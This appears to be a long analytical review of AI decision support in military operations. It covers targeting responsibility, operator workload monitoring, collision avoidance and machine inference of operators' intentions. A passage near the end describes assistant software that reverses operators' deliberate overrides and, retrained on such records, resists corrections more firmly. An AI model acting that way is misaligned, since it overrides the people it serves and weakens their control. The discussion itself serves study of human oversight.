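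The opposing case begins with how badly people judge one another in combat. Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) is about weapons that select targets themselves, but much of its argument also applies to decision support. Heller thinks critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. Nathan Wood argues that surrender is judged by outward signs rather than private thoughts. Heller extends this point to most legal tests, which he says depend on signs such as a uniform or gunfire.

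Heller tests this on an example from Human Rights Watch, where a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns are obviously toys, the task is mainly to recognise objects, and a machine may do it well. If they look real and the mother shouts nothing helpful, Heller concedes that a person would be better at understanding her fear and seeing that the children are playing. But he then imagines the soldier as a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, has recently seen a friend die, and is therefore very likely to make a serious mistake.

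Heller is right that machines should be compared with real soldiers, but he is less convincing about how much an observer can tell from outward signs. He lists delivering ammunition to the front as an act that is clear from the outside, but an observer has to know that the boxes contain ammunition and that the truck is going to a firing position. His evidence of machine skill includes a system that sorts photographs of consumer goods with about 95 per cent accuracy, which is weak evidence that a machine could interpret dusty video of a truck. He accepts that human understanding will matter in some cases of direct participation. Those cases include many of the people whom armies now use software to find.

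Decision support also changes the comparison between humans and machines, because an exhausted soldier still has to read the screen. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that such systems can restrict or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Anyone persuaded by Heller's account of human weakness therefore has reason to want better machines, but also to doubt that a tired officer's approval adds much to the machine's output.

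### Who is responsible for a wrong output

Armed forces do not treat software as responsible for an attack. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The text is unpublished, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June, describes it. The doctrine holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tools they use, and warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. In the same document, the Pentagon says it expects future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it.

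A state is responsible for violations of the law of war by its armed forces, even if no individual has committed a crime. To convict an individual of the war crime of attacking civilians, prosecutors generally have to prove intent, though some courts have accepted recklessness. An attack based on an honest and reasonable mistake is usually not a crime, and it may not have violated the law at all.

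Suppose an officer approves a strike on the passenger in the car, who turns out to be a dentist with a fighter's old phone. If the officer made every feasible check and nothing pointed to the mistake, the attack may have been lawful. If the file showed that the phone had changed hands and the officer had time to read it, the state probably failed in its duty to take precautions. The officer's criminal guilt would depend on what he knew and whether he deliberately ignored the risk. A commander who had ordered 20-second reviews, knowing that the system often mistook owners of second-hand phones for the previous owners, might be more to blame than the officer.

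Heller argues that critics overstate the resulting "accountability gap", and that criminal responsibility does not differ significantly between autonomous weapons and human soldiers. Armies also killed people by mistake, without anyone going to prison, long before they had such software. Human Rights Watch replies that AI makes redress harder, because the systems are opaque, private companies supply them, and secrecy keeps outsiders from examining them. Both can be right, because the law may cover a case that nobody can prove.

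An investigator would need to know what score the officer saw, which version of the software produced it, what other information was on the screen and how long the officer looked at it. An army could record all of this automatically. Without this record, the officer can say he relied on the system, the developers can say they only offered a suggestion, and the dentist's family cannot find out which check failed.

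## Measuring an operator's workload, fatigue and attention

An officer who has checked targets all night may approve one they would have questioned at the start of the shift. Pilots and drone crews also make mistakes when they have too much to do or too little sleep, and armed forces would like software that gives a warning before that happens. *Measuring aviator workload using EEG* explains that the US Army is particularly concerned about its helicopter pilots, who often fly low and close to obstacles. If software could predict when a pilot would become overloaded, the aircraft could sound an alert or take over some of the work.

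Workload is roughly the mental effort a task takes. Fatigue and attention need separate measurements, because a drowsy operator watching an empty road has a low workload but may still miss a car.

### From a heartbeat to a label

A system that monitors an operator first collects signals from the body. A cap of electrodes can record the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), a chest strap times the heartbeats, and a wristband measures how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases with sweat. Cameras can also track eye movements, and microphones can record the voice.

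*Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress During Real Flight* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) recorded 35 pilots on real training flights in a small Cessna. Each pilot wore a chest strap and a wristband that together cost about $390. Each flew a takeoff, a steep turn, a stall and a landing with an instructor on board.

The software first discarded bad data, since vibration and movement disturb the sensors. It then cut each manoeuvre into 30-second windows, starting a new one every 10 seconds, so a landing of average length produced about 13. For each window it calculated up to 102 features, such as the average heart rate and the number of sudden rises in skin conductance. It also rescaled each pilot's readings, because a heart rate that is normal for one person may be high for another. A classifier scored every window, and the software combined the scores into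 a single rating of high or low for the whole manoeuvre.

Some features are useless when measured over short periods. One common measure compares slow and fast variations in the heart's rhythm. Across these manoeuvres, which lasted one to three minutes, its reliability was 0.007 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A longer recording would help, but an overloaded pilot may not be able to wait several minutes.

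### Which answer counts as correct

Training the classifier also requires labels, but nobody can observe workload directly. Researchers usually base the label on the difficulty of the task, how well the person performed, or what the person reported afterwards. These invented cases show how the three measures can give different results.

| | Task difficulty | Performance | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
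| A veteran lands in a strong crosswind | High | Good | Low workload |
| A drowsy operator watches an empty road | Low | Misses a car | Low workload |
| A trainee steers three drones and forgets one | High | Poor | Moderate workload |

A system trained on task difficulty would learn to offer the veteran help he does not need. One trained on performance might treat the drowsy operator as overloaded and take work away, which could make him sleepier.

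Xu and colleagues used self-report. The pilots rated their workload and stress from 0 to 10 after each manoeuvre, and the choice of manoeuvre accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in workload ratings. Part of the rest came from pilots using the scale differently, so the researchers corrected for each pilot's habits and for the manoeuvre:

Adjusted rating = rating − pilot's average − manoeuvre's average + overall average

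A pilot who averages 6 and rates a landing 7 is 1 point above their own average. Landings average 5.6, which is 0.7 above the 4.9 average for all manoeuvres, so subtracting that difference gives an adjusted rating of 0.3. Anything above zero counts as "high", so the label means "more than usual for this pilot and this manoeuvre", not "too much". A pilot who struggled throughout and rated everything 9 would get a "low" label for the landing, because pilots rate landings harder than the average manoeuvre.

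### One signal with several causes

Skin conductance rises when the nervous system prepares the body for action, whatever the reason. Xu and colleagues list physical effort, heat, novelty and talking to the instructor as possible causes besides stress. Caffeine, nicotine, lack of sleep and medication can also affect the readings, and they did not systematically record these factors. Interest may have a similar effect, so a pilot who is enjoying a difficult flight could produce much the same readings as one who is afraid.

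A stress monitor can easily pick up something other than stress. Wrist temperature drifted steadily during the flights, so it partly measured how long the pilot had been in the air. Because all the pilots flew the manoeuvres in the same order, time in the air also indicated which manoeuvre they were flying. Xu and colleagues scored their classifiers by combining precision and recall, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.5. When they removed temperature from their most stable stress classifier, its score fell from 0.61 to 0.49, so some of its apparent ability to detect stress may have come from tracking elapsed time.

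Information about the task can help to separate the causes. Kostenko, Rauffet and Coppin combined body signals with task information in *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data* (2022), which studied 22 people monitoring a simulated swarm of drones. A monitor that also recorded the control room's temperature could give sweat less weight when the room was hot. Simply adding sensors may not help, since the full set of 102 features in the Cessna study did not consistently do better than a single type of signal.

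### Pilots the software has not met

Squadrons regularly receive new pilots, so a monitor has to either work on people it wasn't trained on or take time to learn each new pilot's signals. Xu and colleagues tested how well their classifiers worked on new pilots by training them on 34 pilots, testing them on the 35th, and repeating this until each pilot had been left out once. They also ran two tests in which the classifiers had already been trained on other data from the same pilot. The table gives the best score from each test.

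| What the software had to judge | Stress | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| A new pilot | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| A known pilot, with parts of the same manoeuvre in the training data | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| A known pilot, on a manoeuvre absent from the training data | 0.53 | 0.39 |

The software could have achieved the strong result in the second row by recognising the manoeuvre, because neighbouring windows share 20 of their 30 seconds and every window from a manoeuvre has the same label. When the researchers held back a whole manoeuvre for testing, training on data from the same pilot no longer gave an advantage. This was a hard test, because it left only three manoeuvres per pilot for training, so personal calibration may still work with data from many flights.

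Brain signals also vary between people. *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification* (2026) used light to measure blood flow in the brain, and found that classification performance was substantially worse for people who were not in the training data. *FOCUS* (2026) adds that the patterns an EEG picks up can change with the person, the task and the setting. Signals can also drift during a single session. *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* (Singh, Chanel and Roy, 2021) describes this drift as a neglected problem in testing.

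Some results are better. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* describes an earlier EEG system that reached 82.6 per cent accuracy in a simulator on pilots new to the system. In another simulator experiment, with only seven pilots, software distinguished fatigue, high workload, distraction and a normal state with 75 per cent accuracy. Guessing would get about 25 per cent if the states were equally common. Xu and colleagues also list a study by Guo and colleagues that used heart rhythms to sort the fatigue of 90 pilots in real flight into three levels, with 89 per cent accuracy. An army would need to know whether the test pilots were new to the software before relying on such a figure.

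### A simulator that responds to the pilot

Even an accurate monitor is useful only if a person or system responds to it in a way that helps. Van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025), in *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, tested an automated response with 15 Royal Netherlands Air Force pilots. Each pilot wore an EEG cap and flew five two-minute trials in a flight simulator, with difficulty levels ranging from clear weather to heavy fog with a false horizon. After each trial, a classifier labelled the pilot's workload high or low. The next trial was one level easier after a "high" and one level harder after a "low". For comparison, each pilot also flew five trials that went from the easiest level to the hardest regardless of the EEG readings.

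The adaptive version made no significant difference to workload, engagement, simulator sickness or flying performance. With 15 pilots, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the classifier's output also suggests that the system was not adapting properly. The classifier gave five of the pilots the same label throughout, however hard the flight was. The adaptive trials began at level three, so a pilot always labelled "high" would drop to level one and spend the last three trials there, while a pilot always labelled "low" would spend them at level five.

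The classifier came from an earlier experiment with six other pilots and had been 78 per cent accurate on their data. The researchers had raised the workload in that experiment by adding a memory task based on sounds, but in the new one they did so by making it harder for the pilots to see. Van Weelden and colleagues acknowledge that the software may have learned to detect listening, or doing two things at once, rather than workload in general.

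Another weakness of the design was that the software had only two labels, neither of which meant that the difficulty was right. Even a perfect classifier would have changed the difficulty after almost every trial for a pilot who was already at the right level. Van Weelden and colleagues suggest adding a middle category. They also recommend a short calibration for each pilot and, in early tests, a person who can correct the software's decisions.

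After the researchers explained the two versions, ten of the 15 pilots preferred the adaptive one. None had noticed that it was responding to them. One pilot liked not knowing what would come next. A random order would also be unpredictable, so the researchers propose testing a sham version.

### False alarms and misses

A wrong label in a training simulator leaves the trainee at the wrong level for a few minutes. In a control room, a false alarm could move a drone from an operator who was handling it well to a colleague who was already busy. The first operator may then have to ask what happened to the drone. If the monitor fails to detect that an operator is overloaded, the operator gets no help, and a supervisor who trusts the monitor may stop looking for other signs of trouble.

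Xu and colleagues give error rates for one of their stress classifiers, which found 70 per cent of the manoeuvres labelled "high" and wrongly flagged 47 per cent of the others. About half of the manoeuvres were labelled "high", so a flight with four manoeuvres would produce roughly two flags, one of them wrong. Dangerous overload should be much rarer. If it occurred in 10 manoeuvres out of 100, the classifier would raise 49 flags at the same rates, only 7 of them correct, and miss 3 cases. These rates are probably optimistic, because the classifier's score fell from 0.61 to 0.51 under a stricter procedure for choosing its settings.

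The researchers conclude that such error rates are too high to justify intervening during a flight. They suggest using the flags in the debriefing, where an instructor can ask about a manoeuvre and dismiss a false alarm in seconds. They also warn against using the output for grading, discipline or licensing, and call for informed consent and limits on who can see the data. Nothing in the study suggests that a pilot has lost a licence this way, but someone who did not know how often the system was wrong could mistake a reading of "stressed" for a medical finding.

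A designer can reduce false alarms by making the system respond only when it is very confident, as Afergan (2014) did in a simulation of drone route planning. This method is likely to cause more misses, and it works only if the software is well calibrated.

### When help adds to the work

Automated help can raise an operator's workload. For example, a monitor may mistake a burst of activity for overload when the operator is managing well, prompting the software to take over a task. The operator then has to notice the change, check what the software is doing and perhaps take the task back. This extra work produces the same signals that set off the monitor, so the software may take over a second task. If the help instead brings the signals down, the software may respond by returning all the work at once.

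*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) provides some evidence that automated help can increase an operator's workload at first. In this non-military experiment, people used both hands to control a robot remotely. On the first task, the average rating of mental workload was 4.3 in the group without help and 5.9 and 6.2 in the two groups with it. The paper attributes the higher ratings to the effort of learning how the automation behaved. The gap had narrowed by the second task, when the averages were 7.4 without help and 7.9 and 8.0 with it. Each group was made up of different people, so some of the gap may have existed before the experiment.

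Afergan's design limited the disruption by changing only parts of the display the user had no reason to be watching. This preserves the operator's understanding of the situation but rules out the most valuable help, such as taking over a drone the operator is struggling to control. Newer systems can intervene in more varied ways. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes cockpit software in which a language model adapts its guidance to the pilot's measured workload. If the measurement is wrong, even well-written guidance adds to what the pilot has to read.

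### Inferring emotion

Some designers also want to identify what the operator is feeling. This could matter because a frustrated operator may want the software to stop helping, while a frightened one may want it to do more. A fast heartbeat and sweaty skin show that the body is aroused, but the software still has to infer whether the cause is fear, anger or excitement. Even the pilots' own ratings of stress and workload overlapped in the Cessna study, with a correlation of 0.63.

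The robot experiment offers limited support for the idea. One of its two assisted groups received help that adapted to the emotional state the software detected. On the first task, this group reported fewer negative feelings than the other assisted group, and its members did not feel that they had lost control. The system may have read their emotions correctly, or they may simply have preferred help that varied. Distinguishing these explanations would require a third kind of help that varied just as much but did not respond to the operator. The laboratory result also does not show that the software would work on a drone crew in combat, whose members may be trained to hide what they feel.

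### Preventing a crash without judging the pilot

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can save a pilot who has lost consciousness, although it measures nothing about the pilot. Pilots can lose consciousness when tight turns drain the blood from their heads, become disoriented in cloud, or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget the ground. Auto GCAS handles all three the same way. As Doby explained in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (2014), it compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

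The system waits until the last moment at which this manoeuvre would still work. A simplified example shows what that involves. A fighter is 1,000 metres above flat ground, diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second, so it loses 177 metres of height every second. Rolling upright takes one second. The aircraft then pulls up at five times the force of gravity, about four of which go into bending its path upwards:

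Height lost while rolling = 177 m

Height lost while pulling up = 250² ÷ (4 × 9.8) × (1 − cos 45°) = 467 m

Time left = (1,000 − 177 − 467) ÷ 177 = 2 seconds

If the pilot does nothing for two seconds, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system has to act, whether the pilot is unconscious or looking at a map. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes the software as judging that a pilot who ignores its warning is incapacitated, but the calculation does not depend on that judgement.

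Auto GCAS can still make both kinds of error. The FAA, the American civil aviation regulator, sponsored tests of a version for light aircraft that measured "protection", meaning prevented collisions, and "nuisance", meaning inappropriate activations. The FAA VAIL Project lists "Do No Harm" as the most important requirement for such a system, and the US Air Force's Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary. Waiting until the last moment reduces unnecessary activations, because a pilot who was in control would nearly always have pulled up earlier. If the system interrupts a deliberate low dive, the pilot can override it.

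According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It also says that the system can prevent 98 per cent of deaths in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, and that these make up three quarters of all F-16 deaths. Checking the 98 per cent figure would require knowing how many aircraft crashed with the system working, as well as how many it saved.

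Deciding what counts as a save can require a judgement about the pilot, which the system itself does not make. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents in F-22s, whose version of the system uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the software sounded an alert over the sea and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. The Safety Center called it a save because it concluded that he had been disoriented and would probably have kept descending without the alert.

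Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment. When a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan had not yet fitted the system, because its older aircraft needed new flight-control hardware first. A former instructor told NOWnews that it might not have saved the pilot. The system uses data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it would not have worked if that computer had failed.

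Auto GCAS works so well partly because height and speed are easy to measure and pilots almost never intend to hit the ground. Other tasks sometimes allow a similar approach. In one laboratory simulation of uncrewed vehicles, automation stepped in when an operator's accuracy at spotting changes fell below a threshold. Operators then noticed more changes and had a lower workload than with automation that was always on. The simulation could measure accuracy because its designers knew which changes the operator had missed. When an intelligence officer approves a target, the software usually has no correct answer to compare with the officer's decision, so the decision alone cannot show whether the officer is too tired to continue.

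## Inferring what an operator knows and means to do

A heart monitor may show that a drone operator is under strain, but it cannot show whether the operator has noticed that fuel is low, or whether they turned the aircraft round on purpose. An assistant, meaning software that advises an operator during a task, needs to estimate what the operator knows and intends. If it warns about everything, the operator has to find the one new fact among many they already know. If it corrects every departure from the plan, it will also correct those the operator had good reason to make.

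People who work together rely on a shared mental model, or common understanding of the job. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides this into a task model, which covers goals and processes, and a team model, which covers roles and expectations. An AI assistant with only a task model might record that nobody has checked the fuel, but not whose job it was.

### What the operator has seen and forgotten

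Operators may not have read what their screens have shown them, although it is easiest to assume that they know it. On the Vincennes, the airliner's altitude was on the air-warfare officer's console, but he had not read it. An AI assistant that assumed he knew it would have had no reason to tell him that the airliner was climbing.

People also forget what they have seen. *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind* estimates this for players in a simulated rescue mission, who find injured people and may have to come back for them later. Leaving out some details, the calculation is:

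Strength of a memory = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + ...)

Odds of forgetting = exp((threshold − strength) ÷ noise)

Each t is the time since one occasion on which the player saw or dealt with the victim, so recent and repeated contact makes the memory stronger. Suppose a drone operator sees a damaged bridge once, and the designers have set the noise to 1 and the threshold so that the chance of forgetting is 50 per cent after four minutes. After 16 minutes, the chance that the operator has forgotten the bridge is 67 per cent. If the operator looked at it again four minutes ago, the chance is only 40 per cent. An assistant that issues reminders above 50 per cent would remind the operator who looked once but not the one who looked twice. It would issue the reminder even if the operator had written the bridge down on paper and didn't need it.

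The same paper describes a model that learns a player's habits, in this case whether the player treats every victim on the way or goes to the critical ones first. It predicted about 85 per cent of choices correctly at first and 100 per cent after 20 to 25 decisions. The early figure overstates how well the model could tell the strategies apart, because in some rooms both led to the same choice and either prediction counted as correct. An assistant could use such a model to step in only when it predicts a poor choice. But a drone operator has many more strategies to choose from than the two available to these players.

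### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

When an assistant detects that an operator has left out a step, the right response depends on why the operator left it out. The psychologist James Reason sorted human errors into slips, lapses and mistakes, and separated them from deliberate violations. The table applies his categories to an invented case in which a drone is approaching a shared airfield with its lights off, contrary to procedure. The last row adds a case in which the operator deliberately departs from procedure and is right to do so.

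| Kind of departure | Why the lights are off | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The operator pressed the wrong switch | Point out the switch |
| Lapse | The operator forgot | Give a reminder |
| Mistake | The operator thinks the rule applies only at night | State the rule |
| Violation | The operator is skipping steps to save time | Warn the operator or tell a supervisor |
| Justified change | A controller has ordered lights off because of an attack | Do nothing |

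The aircraft's data could be nearly the same in every row. A reminder would help an operator who had forgotten, but in the case in the last row, it could lead an obedient operator to light up a target.

### How a role shapes the reading of behaviour

*OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, 2025) uses Reason's categories to design an ontology, a set of formally defined concepts and relations that software can reason with. A scenario has goals, tasks and roles, and each role sets expectations. The software classes what a person does as task-oriented behaviour, deviation or deception, and interprets it as confirming or contradicting the expectations. Logical rules connect these classes. For example, task-oriented behaviour can only lead to a confirmation, and a deviation can only lead to a contradiction.

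In one of their two worked examples, a worker and a robot collect parts for a kit in a factory. The worker skips a bin, which doesn't match how an assembler behaves in the robot's task model. The robot checks the kit and confirms that the part is missing. It then has to judge whether the worker forgot the part, wrongly thought this kit did not need it, or was saving time. Depending on the answer, it may fetch the part, remind the worker or raise a safety concern.

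The other example is poker, where a player who avoids eye contact may be bluffing. Poker players expect bluffs, so deceptive behaviour can confirm their expectations.

OntoPret provides the vocabulary for these judgements, but no tested way to find the true reason for a skipped bin. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that using it in practice would require a separate reasoning system and a large amount of data about the particular job.

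Ellis and colleagues did not test OntoPret on military operators, but a hypothetical example shows where the chain from scenario to interpretation can fail. Suppose an operator is flying a drone ahead of a convoy. The scenario is getting the convoy through safely, the operator's role is lookout, and the software is set to expect the camera to stay on the road. A patrol then reports a mortar in an orchard to the east by voice radio, and the operator turns the drone towards it. The software does not receive voice radio, so it classes the turn as a deviation.

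That classification is correct, because a contradiction means only that the behaviour and the expectation disagree, and the expectation may be out of date. The assistant will make mistakes if its designers treat every contradiction as the operator's error and have the software swing the camera back to the road.

A wrong role causes more lasting trouble. Suppose the commander tells the operator to act as a decoy, but nobody updates the software.

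| What the operator does | Reading if the role is "lookout" | Reading if the role is "decoy" |
|---|---|---|
| Circles over an empty road | Deviation, perhaps a lapse | Task-oriented behaviour |
| Broadcasts a false position | Deviation, or deception of the operator's own side | Expected deception of the enemy |

The operator is doing the job properly, but each further circle adds to the apparent evidence of error or disloyalty. The software already has an accurate record of the flight, so better sensors would not help.

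### Artificial advisers for rescue teams

The largest attempt to build assistants that model their users was probably Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), which DARPA (2019) set up to give machines basic social skills, including theory of mind. Aptima, the company that evaluated the results, gives the example of software that recommends a route to a rescue team but cannot infer why the team departs from that route. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) lists four main studies, all in versions of the video game Minecraft.

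*Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early study with 64 teams of three. Each team had 15 minutes to find and treat victims in a collapsed office building. Ordinary victims were worth 10 points and critical victims 50, but all three players had to be present to wake a critical victim.

The researchers also planted a false belief. Players could leave numbered blocks as signals to one another. Two players had a key in which block 1 meant "no victim" and block 2 meant "regular victim", while the third player's key had the two meanings swapped. Nobody told the players that their keys might differ. The artificial agents had to work out which player had the swapped key.

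Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, explain how one agent, ToMCAT, did this. Like inverse planning, it works backwards from actions. In a simplified version, each player is equally likely to have the odd key and follows their own key 90 per cent of the time. If player 3 leaves block 1 beside a regular victim, the chance that player 3 has the odd key rises from 33 to 82 per cent:

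0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.82

A second block 1 beside a victim raises it to 98 per cent. The real model learned from recorded missions how players used the blocks, and allowed for the possibility that the team had agreed on one meaning. It also assumed that players noticed every victim in view and remembered each one for about five seconds.

ToMCAT identified the right player in 65 per cent of 52 missions, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. On another 12 missions, it scored 41 per cent and human observers scored 33 per cent, which presumably means it was right on five missions and they were right on four.

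Several of ToMCAT's errors came from failing to make the distinctions that an assistant most needs to make. One player deliberately changed plan and used block 2 to mark rooms full of rubble, but ToMCAT treated this as evidence of the odd key because there were no victims nearby. It also misinterpreted slips that players had already corrected, when they put down the wrong block and immediately replaced it. ToMCAT did not use the players' conversation, which might have explained the rubble markers.

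Freeman and colleagues compared six AI agents with human observers on four tests, including predicting the team's score and whether a misinformed player would enter a room. The agents nearly always beat guessing, but the human baseline was higher than every agent's result on every test. The agents lagged furthest behind when inferring players' false beliefs and predicting the actions that followed from them. The comparison is inexact because the people watched video and listened to the players, while the agents received the game's data.

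### Whether the advice helped

A later ASIST study let the agents send text messages to the players. According to *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind*, 15 teams had no adviser, 14 had a human one and 84 had one of six artificial advisers. The advisers could follow what each player did and saw, but did not know where undiscovered victims were.

*Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) reports that even the human advisers made no significant difference to performance. The two groups had so few teams that the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Teams with Pynadath's own AI adviser had the lowest mission scores, though they had also started with weaker gaming skills. The adviser estimated qualities such as coordination and motivation, and chose messages that it calculated would improve them. It had no model of the rescue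 task, and its designers admit that setting it up involved a lot of guesswork.

Some of its messages may have worked better than others. After it pointed out that a player was ignoring a teammate's requests, this happened less often in 12 of 18 missions. If each mission had an even chance of showing a decrease, at least 12 would do so about one time in eight. When it suggested that someone help a player with many unanswered requests, the problem became less frequent in only two of 20 missions.

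In *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) looked at messages from all six artificial advisers. About 14 per cent stated what a player seemed to think or need, such as help with a critical victim. Teams that received more of these messages tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. Williams and colleagues suggest that players may already have known these things, or that the messages may have interfered with their understanding of their teammates. The advisers may also have sent more of these messages to teams that were already struggling. The correlation nearly disappeared when the researchers used the share of such messages instead of their number, so it is weak evidence that the content did harm.

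*Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (2023), by the same researchers, found higher scores when more of the messages shared information or reported progress, and lower scores when more of them were encouragement. An adviser told one team 38 times in 15 minutes to keep going and do its best teamwork. An adviser needs little theory of mind to report that five victims are waiting for transport, and the report can be useful even if the adviser has misjudged the player.

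### When theory of mind is worth using

The rescue missions may have been a poor test of social reasoning. Nikolos Gurney, who helped build the adviser that Pynadath describes, argues in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that players could do well without rich social interaction, so the advisers' theory of mind had little to contribute. The human advisers also had no measurable effect, which is consistent with this explanation. Players could also tell one another when they needed help. The artificial advisers might still have done poorly at a task that did require social reasoning.

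Gurney proposes a model of when a system should reason about another mind at all, since doing so takes computing power and can lead to wrong conclusions. The system should start if:

a × I + b × (1 − T) + c × |R − 1| > threshold

I measures how much the two sides' information differs, from 0 to 1. T measures how well the system can solve the problem by ordinary analysis, also from 0 to 1. R is the system's reasoning ability divided by its estimate of the other side's, so the last term grows when the two seem badly matched. The letters a, b and c are weights. A further test then determines whether to accept or discard the resulting estimate, based on the strength of the evidence, the system's ability and the complexity of the situation.

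Suppose, for illustration, that the weights and the threshold in the convoy example are all 1. While the operator and the software have nearly the same data and a standard procedure applies, the values might be I = 0.1, T = 0.9 and R = 1. The total is 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the software should simply follow the procedure. After the radio message about the mortar, the values might be I = 0.8 and T = 0.4. The total is then 1.4, which is above the threshold, so the software should consider what the operator knows.

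Gurney calls a difference in information a necessary condition, but the formula can pass the threshold without one if the other terms are large enough. Gurney acknowledges this and suggests that multiplying by I might work better. The model covers only a single encounter between two parties in conflict, and its weights are still unknown. It has not yet been validated, and Gurney plans to begin with simulations.

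An assistant would also have difficulty estimating I. Software that does not receive radio messages may have no sign that the operator has learned anything new. It would then calculate a low value for I and stick to the procedure just when considering the operator's reasons would matter most.

*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier controlled studies had not conclusively shown that artificial theory of mind improves an agent's performance or its interactions with people.

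### When the assistant misreads its user

If an assistant wrongly infers that the operator has noticed a danger, it withholds the warning. This may be worse than having no assistant, because an operator who is used to selective warnings could take silence to mean that there is no danger.

An assistant can also make the opposite error and correct an operator who was right to depart from procedure. These unwanted corrections can become more common as operators become more skilled. Suppose an assistant recognises 80 per cent of errors, but also mistakes 10 per cent of deliberate, correct departures for errors. If new operators depart from procedure 100 times and 60 of those departures are errors, the assistant corrects 48 errors and 4 good decisions. If only 20 of an experienced crew's 100 departures are errors, it corrects 16 errors and 8 good decisions. A third of its corrections are then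 wrong, which gives the experienced crew good reason to ignore the assistant, including the 16 times it is right.

Software is especially likely to misread an override, because the operator is doing something it has calculated to be wrong. If the software mistakes the override for a slip and reverses it, the operator has to repeat the command, perhaps while a mortar crew is preparing to fire. If it mistakes a slip for an override, the error goes uncorrected. Designers can limit the harm by letting the software reverse only actions that are dangerous and almost never intended, as the F-16's ground-avoidance system does, and by letting the operator overrule it.

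The misreading can persist after the mission if the software records overrides as errors and developers train the next version on those records. If an officer removed a man from a target list because a colleague knew he was a dentist, the new version would learn to treat that removal as a mistake and resist similar corrections more firmly.

### Asking the operator

An assistant can also ask the operator, "Did you mean to leave the road?" The answer would separate a slip from an intended turn, and it could include information that no sensor had recorded. But an operator who has misunderstood the rules would also answer yes. To tell a mistake from a justified change, the assistant has to ask why, which takes longer. An operator who is knowingly breaking the rules may not answer honestly.

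An assistant can decide whether to ask by comparing the time a question takes with the time the operator loses, on average, if it guesses. Suppose a question takes six seconds to read and answer, and a wrong correction delays the operator by a minute. If the assistant has a 30 per cent chance of misreading the turn, guessing loses 18 seconds on average, so it should ask. If the chance is 5 per cent, guessing loses only three seconds, so it should not interrupt. This comparison assumes that the operator has six seconds to spare, so it does not apply to a pilot who has only two seconds left to avoid hitting the ground.

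Designers can make questions less burdensome by choosing when to ask them and how people can answer. Pynadath's adviser could ask a team about possible problems when its members had been mostly idle for a while. In the later ASIST study that Bendell and colleagues describe, players could answer an adviser by picking from a set of replies. This is quicker than typing, but the list may lack the relevant reason because designers write it before the mission.

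Operators could instead tell the assistant about a change before it asks. A button marked "intentional" would take about a second to press, and a menu of roles would let the decoy pilot correct the software once instead of explaining every turn. But crews would have to remember to use these controls when they were busiest, and an operator who pressed the button out of habit would also mark slips as intentional.

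## How well human reviewers catch mistaken readings

Armed forces hope human reviewers will catch mistakes, as when an officer takes a dentist off a target list because a colleague recognised the name. Many people regard a decision-support system's mistakes as less serious than an autonomous weapon's, because a person can correct them before anyone attacks. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, calls this a presumption. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

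How much human review helps depends on the share of the machine's mistakes that reviewers catch and the share of its correct readings that they reject.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a farmer the software has marked as a fighter. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, for example by not looking for an ambulance it did not mark.

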